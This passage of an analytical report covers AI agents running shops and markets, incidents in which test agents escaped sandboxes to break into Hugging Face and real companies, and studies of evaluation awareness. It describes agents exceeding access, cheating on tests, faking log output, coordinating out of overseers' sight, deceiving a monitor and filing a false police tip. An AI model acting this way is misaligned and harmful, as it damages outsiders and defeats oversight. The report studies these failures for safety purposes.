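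Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts that the journalists also talked it into giving away its entire stock. Reporters have an interest in a good story and these had no stake in Claude's success, and they caused a worse outcome than Anthropic's own staff had in the second phase. Because both versions ran in the same newsroom, the trial could have separated the effect of the upgrade from that of the customers, but this would have required a count of losses for each version, and the press accounts consist mainly of anecdotes.

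Andon Labs has added some of these difficulties to its simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in that year. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 later beat its competitors on this test.

### Agents that bargain for human owners

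For Project Deal, its week-long employee market on Slack, Anthropic gave each of the 69 participants $100 to trade with. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. After the trading ended, each received a gift card for $100 plus the value of what they sold, minus the value of what they bought. Every sale was also another participant's purchase, so the gift cards totaled $6,900 however the agents traded.

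Unlike Project Vend, this trial had a comparison group. In two of the four parallel markets, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 or on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus completed about two more deals. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, with a mean price of about $20. If the model made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers.

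The seller's advantage is about 13% of the mean price, within the 7–14% that Zhu and colleagues found in simulated negotiations. The buyer's advantage, about 12%, is far larger than their 1–2%. Since the two experiments used different models and goods, the match on the seller's side may be a coincidence. Instructions mattered less than in simulation. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, whereas the instruction about patience had the largest effect in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*.

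Haiku agents traded only in markets run for study, so nobody exchanged goods at the prices they agreed on. That probably made little difference, because participants did not know which market's deals would be honored and could not intervene. Still, the trial's best-measured result comes from deals that were never carried out.

Participants did not notice the gap. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. An operator who waits for complaints would therefore miss this kind of harm. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or hostile, so the trial provides little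 evidence about dishonest traders. The oddest purchase, a snowboard identical to one the agent's owner already had, was harmless.

### A shop and a café open to the public

Andon Labs opened two larger businesses in April 2026. Andon Market, in San Francisco, is a shop where an agent called Luna, running on Claude models, chooses the products, sets the prices and plans the shifts. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, internet access and a company credit card. The office agent never had direct access to payments.

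etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the budget remained after five months, with revenue of about $20,000. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of Claude. News Anyway gives the rent as $7,500 a month, so five months' rent came to $37,500, almost twice the revenue. If the budget had paid for both rent and Claude, only about $2,500 of the money spent would have gone to stock and the wages of two full-time workers. Andon Labs must have covered some of these costs separately, so the real loss is probably larger than the fall in the budget.

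The office machines reportedly became profitable, but Anthropic does not say whether their profits are net of the cost of running the models. At Andon Market, running the models cost about as much as customers spent in total.

As a manager, the agent wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and took no action for months against an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Staff at Andon Labs eventually prompted it to search its memory and consider whether the employee was a good fit. It recommended dismissal, which they reviewed and carried out. Since people raised the question and made the final decision, this is weak evidence that an agent can manage employees by itself. Andon Labs later replayed the case with seven models, which gave a single event from a real shop some of the repetition that a simulation allows.

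A Gemini-based agent runs the Andon Café in Stockholm. It began with a little over $21,000, according to PC Gamer. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that less than $5,000 was left after sales of more than $5,700, although any new café has start-up costs. According to Willison (2026), the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. On some days it also forgot to order bread, so the café had no sandwiches.

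Those mistakes cost Andon Labs money, but others wasted outsiders' time. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* reports that the agent applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with an invented sketch of the street. A budget limit does not protect the officials who have to handle such an application.

### What small stakes leave untested

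The operators relied on fixed budgets, a limited number of customers and people to do the physical work. At Andon Market, an automated monitor also compares the agent's behaviour with its instructions, and staff can intervene over Slack. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026), so a bad decision by the agent need not cost them their income.

Human helpers make a trial safer by preventing real losses, but they also make it impossible to measure what would have happened without them. Someone stopped the onion contract before either side signed it, and Anthropic took control back from the false chief executive. According to etailment, Andon Labs had to intervene at its shop several times because the agent did not reliably follow labour law.

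There have also been very few sites, and Andon Labs had a part in nearly all the real shops. By contrast, *Vending-Bench* now has many simulated successors, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists five other simulated businesses, from online stores to a supermarket. A few shops are not enough to show that a failure is rare. If a failure had a 45% chance of happening each month, a single shop would still have a 5% chance of avoiding it for five months. A failure with only a 1% chance per month would happen about ten times a month across 1,000 shops. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that Andon Labs began to expand in September 2026, when it opened Pion, the platform behind its businesses, to outside operators.

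Andon Labs therefore has a commercial interest in showing that agents can run companies, and Anthropic sells the model that most of these shops used. Both have published embarrassing failures, which are credible because publishing them goes against those interests. Their claims of improvement deserve more caution until someone without a stake repeats the trials.

Evidence on competition between shopkeeping agents also still comes from simulation. The shop in Anthropic's office competed with a free fridge. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three models ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email one another. They began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Real customers might have complained about the agreement or shopped elsewhere, and a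 regulator might have investigated.

None of these trials was large enough to test contagion. One office shop can buy overpriced tungsten cubes without affecting other tungsten buyers. Anthropic warns that mishaps could cascade if many agents run on similar models and go wrong for similar reasons. An operator would have to let enough agents trade to harm other people in order to observe such a cascade in the field, and the small stakes are meant to prevent that harm.

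### Moltbook, a population that nobody designed as a test

A much larger population formed without any experimenter. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. The site's own counters, reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), showed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. At least about 1.3 million agents had therefore never posted, so the number of registrations is a poor measure of the active population. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and enforced the norms of their communities.

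It is unclear how much of this behaviour came from the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats the forum as having no human users. But agents could register without a link to a human operator, and *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz on a database that exposed millions of access keys. Anyone who had an agent's key could presumably post under its name. A researcher may therefore be unable to tell whether an agent wrote a striking post unprompted, wrote it on its owner's instructions, or did not write it at all.

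Moltbook is a forum, not a market, so it cannot show how a large population of agents would set prices. It is more relevant to contagion, because its members also work as personal assistants and coding agents elsewhere. An agent might read a harmful instruction on the forum and follow it on a computer where it has its owner's passwords. The forum's records contain posts, comments and votes, but not what an agent did next on its owner's machine. Researchers would need logs from thousands of owners to trace an instruction that far, and no operator has the authority to collect them.

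## Incident reports: test environments that let agents reach real systems

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents in their test environments had reached outsiders' computers. Most of the serious cases happened during hacking tests, in which an agent must break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. A market of agents would run in the same kinds of sandbox, so the disclosures are evidence of how those sandboxes fail when the failure isn't staged. Some agents got out through an approved service, others got out through a connection the testers did not know was open, and others misused internet access the testers had granted on purpose.

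### A package service with its own internet connection

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through Artifactory, another company's package manager, which OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory was in effect the only entry on the agents' allowlist, but it could reach the whole internet through the connection it used to download packages. The agents found flaws in Artifactory, including one that its maker did not know about, and made it send requests on their behalf.

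Once online, the agents looked for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

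The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the right flag by cheating. They carried on because the published version of ExploitGym also checks how an agent found the flag, and they were trying to pass that check, which OpenAI's own version did not include.

Unsolvable tasks contributed a good deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A market operator could create the same pressure without noticing, for instance by telling a buying agent to find toner at a price no approved supplier offers.

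OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and an internal research model that it never meant to release drove most of the activity. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a released product would behave this way. It is more useful for judging the sandbox, which had to contain the models without relying on them to restrain themselves.

OpenAI had also repaired Artifactory days before the attack. On 4 July, heavy use by agents took the service down. The security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one route that the agents had used and rebuilt the service. But it still had its own internet connection, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

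### What a population of agents added

OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them later took part in the attack. Each agent had its own sandbox and task, but they could all write to the package service, which they used as a message board. Wu and colleagues had found the same weakness in public test set-ups.

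The agents shared discoveries quickly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an agent that decided its task had no legitimate solution and posted the first message on the new board on 8 July. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours, and within four hours they had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. One agent later found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of others were using it within hours.

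A simple calculation with assumed figures shows why this matters. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. Then

chance that at least one gets out = 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%,

whether or not the agents can communicate. If they can't, an average of 1.2 agents get out. If they can, and the first one out tells all the others how to follow, the average is about 840. Tests on single agents could give a reasonable estimate of how likely an escape is and still badly underestimate its size.

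The agents also pooled their resources. One handed its work to another that had the same task but a larger budget. Others ended their own runs so that the group could learn how the scoring worked. They may have had little to lose, since some of them believed that their cheating had already spoiled their results. Even so, an operator who caps each agent's budget, or who assumes that each agent pursues only its own reward, would misjudge such a group.

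Agents influenced one another's decisions too. OpenAI describes one that paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Some agents refused to take part. One, quoted in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. About 500 of the 1,200 agents stayed out of the attack, but the other roughly 700 still attacked Hugging Face.

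The agents were poorly organised. They got in the way of one another's work and ignored requests to pause. But they did not need to be well organised, because each discovery stayed on the board until one of them found a use for it.

OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. If that is right, developers who train agents to negotiate and delegate, as a market requires, may also make them harder to isolate from one another. OpenAI's explanation is based on its own reading of its training records, and no outsider has tested it so far.

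### An offline test that was online

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, a contractor, had built the test environments. They were supposed to have no internet access, and Claude was told in its instructions that they had none. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, so the agents could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environments.

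In the most harmful case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it in four runs. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it recognised at some point that the company was real but carried on. Anthropic later reported that the model also deleted records.

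Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public catalogue, intending it for a fictional company. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 did not know existed, and the model used its credentials to get further into the company's systems. This case is the closest of the Anthropic incidents to contagion because the harm reached people whom neither the testers nor the agent had in mind.

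An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In a properly sealed test, an agent can attack a fictional company with a real company's name without affecting the real one. Once the connection was open, the shared name led the agent to a particular victim. A simulated office-supplies market has the same problem if its made-up paper merchant shares a name with a real one, since a single configuration error could send real orders to a real warehouse. Designers can easily avoid this by using web addresses that internet standards reserve for testing, which no company can own.

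OpenAI acknowledged incidents involving Irregular and AISI that it said were separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, though these may have different causes.

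Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks. In July it described the incidents as mainly operational failures, in which the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. In September it wrote that the models had considerable evidence that the systems were real and tended to interpret it in whatever way let them continue. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. A false statement that the environment is sealed gives an agent a reason to ignore signs that it is not. Anthropic now asks its contractors to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), which still apply if the barrier fails.

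Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its contractors must now confirm before every test that the environment is sealed. Before a series of runs, they should also have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should check that each task has a solution and monitor the agents in real time. Anthropic also found configuration errors in its own sandboxes. Models had used some of them, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

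### Tests with the web deliberately open

In one of its hacking tests, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 open access to the live internet, so only the rules of the test separated permitted actions from forbidden ones. On 4 August, AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic confirmed in a brief account that the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet with its hacking safeguards off, but did not say who was affected.

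Two months later, Anthropic disclosed cases from everyday web tasks. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes agents that were supposed to use public websites as a visitor would. One agent encountered an error while using a university's online analysis tool and used a flaw in the server to run commands and finish its calculations. Others obtained public records from government databases without paying the fee.

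Several agents submitted forms that they should not have. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step, but submitted a form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased model was meant to practise on a copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model filled in and submitted the real form. On a police page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, Haiku invented a witness who remembered seeing someone matching the suspect's description, although the page described no suspect.

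Anthropic considers the harm minimal, and the police software flagged the false tip as spam. For a market, these small mistakes may be more informative than the hacking. Placing an order also means submitting a form, so a buying agent that expects another confirmation page could buy 500 chairs by accident. Taking the records without paying was also an economic failure, because their owner charged for them.

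A gateway that let agents read pages but not send forms would have stopped the false tip. It probably would not have kept the agents from getting the records, since a request to read paid data can look much like a request to read free data. When an agent works on a copy, as with the practice form, the original should be out of reach. Otherwise, a loading error can lead the agent to act on the original.

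### How long the failures went unnoticed

Most of these failures lasted weeks or months before the developer understood them.

| Failure | Began | Developer found it | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents | 12 May | 19 July | 68 days | A security alert about unusual use of credentials |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | The investigation that followed the alert |
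| First three Anthropic incidents | April, for the earliest | 24 July | About 3 months | A review prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | About 7 months | The collection of records for METR |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | A wider review of Anthropic's records |

The 68-day figure makes OpenAI look better than it should, because one of its teams had noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know about either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. More monitoring would not have solved this part of the problem, since the team had already seen the evidence.

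Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected in its first three incidents, and neither had detected anything. The Philadelphia police, who had filtered out the false tip, still called the two-month delay in telling them "unacceptable".

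The developers had recorded most of the relevant activity, but nobody had read the records. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews after the fact, and only on a sample of its test records. Its first search covered 141,006 runs and missed a set of records that included the fourth incident. The second covered about 481 million records, of which a preliminary scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to read. A person spending one minute on each would need more than 70 working years, and a minute would not be enough for runs like those in the four incidents, which each lasted 10 to 34 hours.

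Developers therefore depend on AI models to investigate AI models, and the two may make the same mistakes. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the old records, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. METR and Redwood relied heavily on GPT-5.6, a version of which had taken part in the attack. In one case, according to a footnote quoted in the forum discussion, the analysing model failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. These are the correlated failures that Tomašev and colleagues warned about. A monitor that judged only an agent's actions, without reading its explanation, could not be persuaded in this way.

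Such reviews are also expensive. The same discussion cites METR's estimate that its investigation used model output, provided by OpenAI, worth about $400,000 at list prices. The investigators had about 1,300 agent records, so the investigation cost roughly $300 per agent for one week of activity. At that rate, fully investigating one week in a market of 1,000 agents would cost about $300,000, far more than most such markets could earn in that time.

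### What the numbers leave out

None of the disclosures gives a general rate at which sandboxes fail. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed were involved in the July incidents, or about one in 23,500. But that total includes runs in which the internet connection was properly closed and nothing could have happened. Anthropic's July report does not include the number of runs with an open connection. If it were 1,000, for example, the rate among those runs would be one in 167.

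Redwood Research reports that in the OpenAI incident, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July, so the 1,200 on the message board made up at most 6% of them. This percentage is an average across several models. The internal research model accounted for about 95% of the activity, so its rate may have been much higher.

AISI's figures are the easiest to interpret because they include all the runs. The rate was 10 out of 122, or 8.2%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 5% to 14%. The figure covers one model in one hacking test with its safeguards off, so it would be a mistake to apply it to agents doing other work, such as buying paper.

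Undetected cases are harder to allow for. Anthropic's larger search found no further incidents of similar severity, but it could only find failures that left signs in the records, and OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with theirs. In more than 7% of the records that METR and Redwood examined, an agent had faked the displayed result of a command. The fakes they saw were obvious trials, and they found no case in which an agent altered the original record. Later attempts may be less clumsy, so operators have good reason to keep the log on a separate computer, as *Airlock* does.

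The outside review of the OpenAI incident was narrow as well. Three investigators worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI chose those dates. That period excluded the first messages in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

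Critics in the forum discussion argued that OpenAI had too much control over the review for it to be called independent. Others replied that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their data proved insufficient. The investigators' findings about what the agents wrote to one another that week deserve considerable trust, since they read the original messages, but they could not establish how often such behaviour occurs or what caused it. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader, as it runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers records from outside the period of the incidents.

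Finally, a developer that does not search its records will not find incidents to disclose, even if they occurred. Anthropic has reported more separate incidents than most companies, but it searched 481 million records, so its count is not evidence that its sandboxes are worse. METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, which would make comparisons between companies more meaningful.

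### Anthropic's internet cut-off

The first responses were temporary. OpenAI delayed its largest training runs and accepted new network controls "at the cost of research velocity" before introducing its stricter isolation rules in August. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and resumed them after adding new safeguards. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August most of this training was running again, although some environments still needed a human check. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that both companies were slowing down rather than stopping.

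On 9 October, Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations, extending an earlier restriction that had covered only hacking tests and some other high-risk ones. The wider ban will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch the kinds of behaviour it had found. Anthropic dropped some public tests and moved others offline. It announced no change to web access for customers' Claude products.

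Anthropic gave up realism for protection when it chose the cut-off. In July it had asked for a broader discussion of how to weigh the two. The cut-off also made its results harder to compare with other developers', because public tests of web search normally run on the live internet.

The main objection is that models benefit from contact with outside resources. A model that has practised only on stored pages will first meet live ones when it is working for a customer, and its developer will learn about its mistakes from the people they affect. The October cases partly support this objection, because many of them began with a fault such as an error message or a form that failed to load. A tidy offline copy would leave out those faults, and the agents might have behaved perfectly in it.

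But most of the behaviour did not require a live website. If Haiku had invented its witness on a stored copy of the police page, Anthropic would have learned just as much and the police would have received nothing. Developers can also add errors and missing pages to an offline copy. OpenAI's decision to train its most capable models offline suggests that it considers the loss acceptable. Live access is most useful for finding mistakes that nobody has thought of, but only if somebody reads the records promptly, and Anthropic took 72 days to do that in the Philadelphia case.

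Anthropic believes that its four hacking incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended, but the same models would still have been reckless wherever they next had a connection. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent further incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic agrees that secure infrastructure is only one layer of defence.

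The cut-off has no fixed end date, and Anthropic does not appear to have lifted it. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's new tools blocked every known case in tests, but neither The Tribune nor Search Engine Journal mentions a standard for calling the tools reliable. Blocking known cases is a low standard. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of incidents, Anthropic would need to stage about 300 different incidents and see the monitor catch them all. These would also have to resemble the incidents that agents will cause in future, and Anthropic admits that before this summer it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and had no permitted solution.

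## Controlled experiments: how agents act when they believe the world is simulated

Isolation removes customers, suppliers and real losses, and can also change the behaviour researchers want to measure. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to judge it, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Psychologists have long known that people in experiments respond to what they think the experimenter wants, and *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) treats language models' response to tests as a machine version of this effect.

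Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. The term covers three separate questions: whether a model can tell it is being tested, whether it says so, and whether it acts differently as a result.

### Noticing a test and mentioning it

In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use substantially better than chance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). Researchers can easily overlook this ability because the models' outputs rarely mention it.

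Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in the internal activity of six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in internal activity between the paired prompts to get a scale from "test" to "real use", on which they could place new prompts. At the best layer of each model, this scale correctly ranked a real user's message against a benchmark question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Benchmark questions differ in style from chat messages, so the scale may partly detect exam-like wording, but a model could also use that wording as a clue that it is being tested.

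The models' answers showed little of this. Each model gave 3,000 answers to questions from an honesty benchmark, and a judge model found no hint of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The models were also hardly more likely to remark on testing when a prompt ranked among the most test-like on the internal scale.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI found a similar gap in a much more capable model. They gave models 100 simulated hacking exercises that secretly tested their conduct. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the thought, so neither figure precisely measures how often the model noticed during the task.

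Other studies also find that models rarely mention being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports an extremely low rate but warns that models are probably sometimes aware without saying so. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A lack of such remarks in the logs of an agent market is only weak evidence that the agents believe the market is real.

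### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The clearest evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's behavior comes from experiments that alter the recognition directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* cites 2025 work in which researchers changed a model's internal representation of being tested, and its willingness to comply with harmful requests changed too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another 2025 experiment, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

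*A Calibrated Instrument* also cites contrasting evidence from Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. The two findings are compatible, because a model can act on a suspicion it never writes down, or write one down without changing its behaviour. An operator who deleted every run containing such a statement would therefore remove some normal behaviour and keep some that the test had distorted.

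The distortion can also go in either direction. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would in real use, while one that suspects a test of its conduct may misbehave less. Suppose that 5% of the sellers in a real office-supplies market would agree to fix prices. In a sealed copy of the market, sellers that think nothing is real do so 20% of the time, those that suspect a conduct test never do, and the rest behave as they would in the real market. All these figures are assumed. If 30% of the sellers think that nothing is real and another 30% suspect a test, then

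measured rate = 0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 0% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%.

Suppose a newer model would behave in the real market just as the older one would, but only 10% of its agents think nothing is real and 50% suspect a test. The measured rate falls to 4%, so the newer model looks twice as honest.

In exercises run by AISI's researchers, Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked outsiders less often, but they also recognised much more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

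### Anthropic's simulated reruns

In September 2026, Anthropic published experiments based on the incidents in which its models had broken into real companies. The most widely repeated figures come from new simulated runs, not from replays of the incidents. An AI auditor simulated the surrounding computers and people. The model's task was to find a hidden flag that it could reach only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious package or similar trap, deceived a person, or broke into somebody else's system.

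Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The difference between the last two is about three runs, which is too small to be meaningful. In its 100 exercises of similar design, AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
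| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than the other models in both sets of results, which is good evidence that it was unusually reckless. The two sets differ so much on the newer models that neither can be used to estimate the rate in real use. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, and part may come from the auditors. Anthropic warns that its auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, and that nobody knows how often agents meet such impossible tasks in ordinary work.

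In every harmful run, Mythos 5 claimed that all or part of the situation was fake. In 76% of these runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the computers were real but described the people as bots or actors. The two newer models also acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was a simulation. The environment was in fact simulated, so the runs cannot show whether the models would have stopped if it had been real.

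### Editing what the agent had seen

Anthropic used records of the incidents to test whether belief in a simulation caused the behaviour. The researchers cut a record at a chosen point, changed what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there while another Claude model supplied the computers' responses. If the belief was the cause, evidence that the internet was real should have made the model stop.

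Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package, the researchers added signs of a live network, such as details of genuine security certificates. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The added evidence made little difference to how often the model acted outside its sandbox, which it still did in about 45% of replays.

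A single line stating that the computer was live on the public internet had a much stronger effect. With that line, no replay published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to publish it. Whether the environment was real therefore affected what Mythos 5 did, but only certainty that it was real stopped the model. A cautious person would stop until someone had confirmed that the target was fake.

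The other two models that Anthropic studied closely responded to different information. The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. It stopped every time when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when they inserted one that it was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, and a record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference. It had assumed it had permission, and a notice on the target's system that access was not permitted cut the rate at which it interacted with the target from about 69% to 23%. A note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

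Belief in a simulation therefore explains only part of what happened. The replays are also biased, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a model that reads a record of its own earlier misconduct may simply continue in the same way.

### Why Anthropic gave stated beliefs less weight

Anthropic had several reasons to stop taking its models' claims about being in a simulation at face value, especially those of Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the original model clearly described incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. The gap is very large, though the comparison is not exact because the copies had to answer a question, while the original model wrote down only what it chose to.

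The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when the researchers called its answer a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When the researchers asked why it was continuing after such an admission, in 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Anthropic also found hints of unstated doubt in the model's internal activity, but it considers the methods it used too unreliable to settle the question.

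Järviniemi and colleagues found the same mismatch between words and actions in AISI's incident, in which Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code in a real programmer's project. Long-running agents periodically condense their earlier work into a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, indicating that the programmer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue with simulated tools.

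Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope when given about four clarifications, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs when given all 16. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs in 25. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the figures include some runs that had not yet harmed anyone.

Five of the other six models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would hurt real people. Only Opus 5.5 never did, and it may have recognised the test. The size of the mismatch depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the programmer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models. Even so, an operator should not rely on interviewing agents before opening a gate, because even sincere answers may not predict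 what the agents do. Anthropic saw an example in a business test, when Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical.

### What to tell the agents

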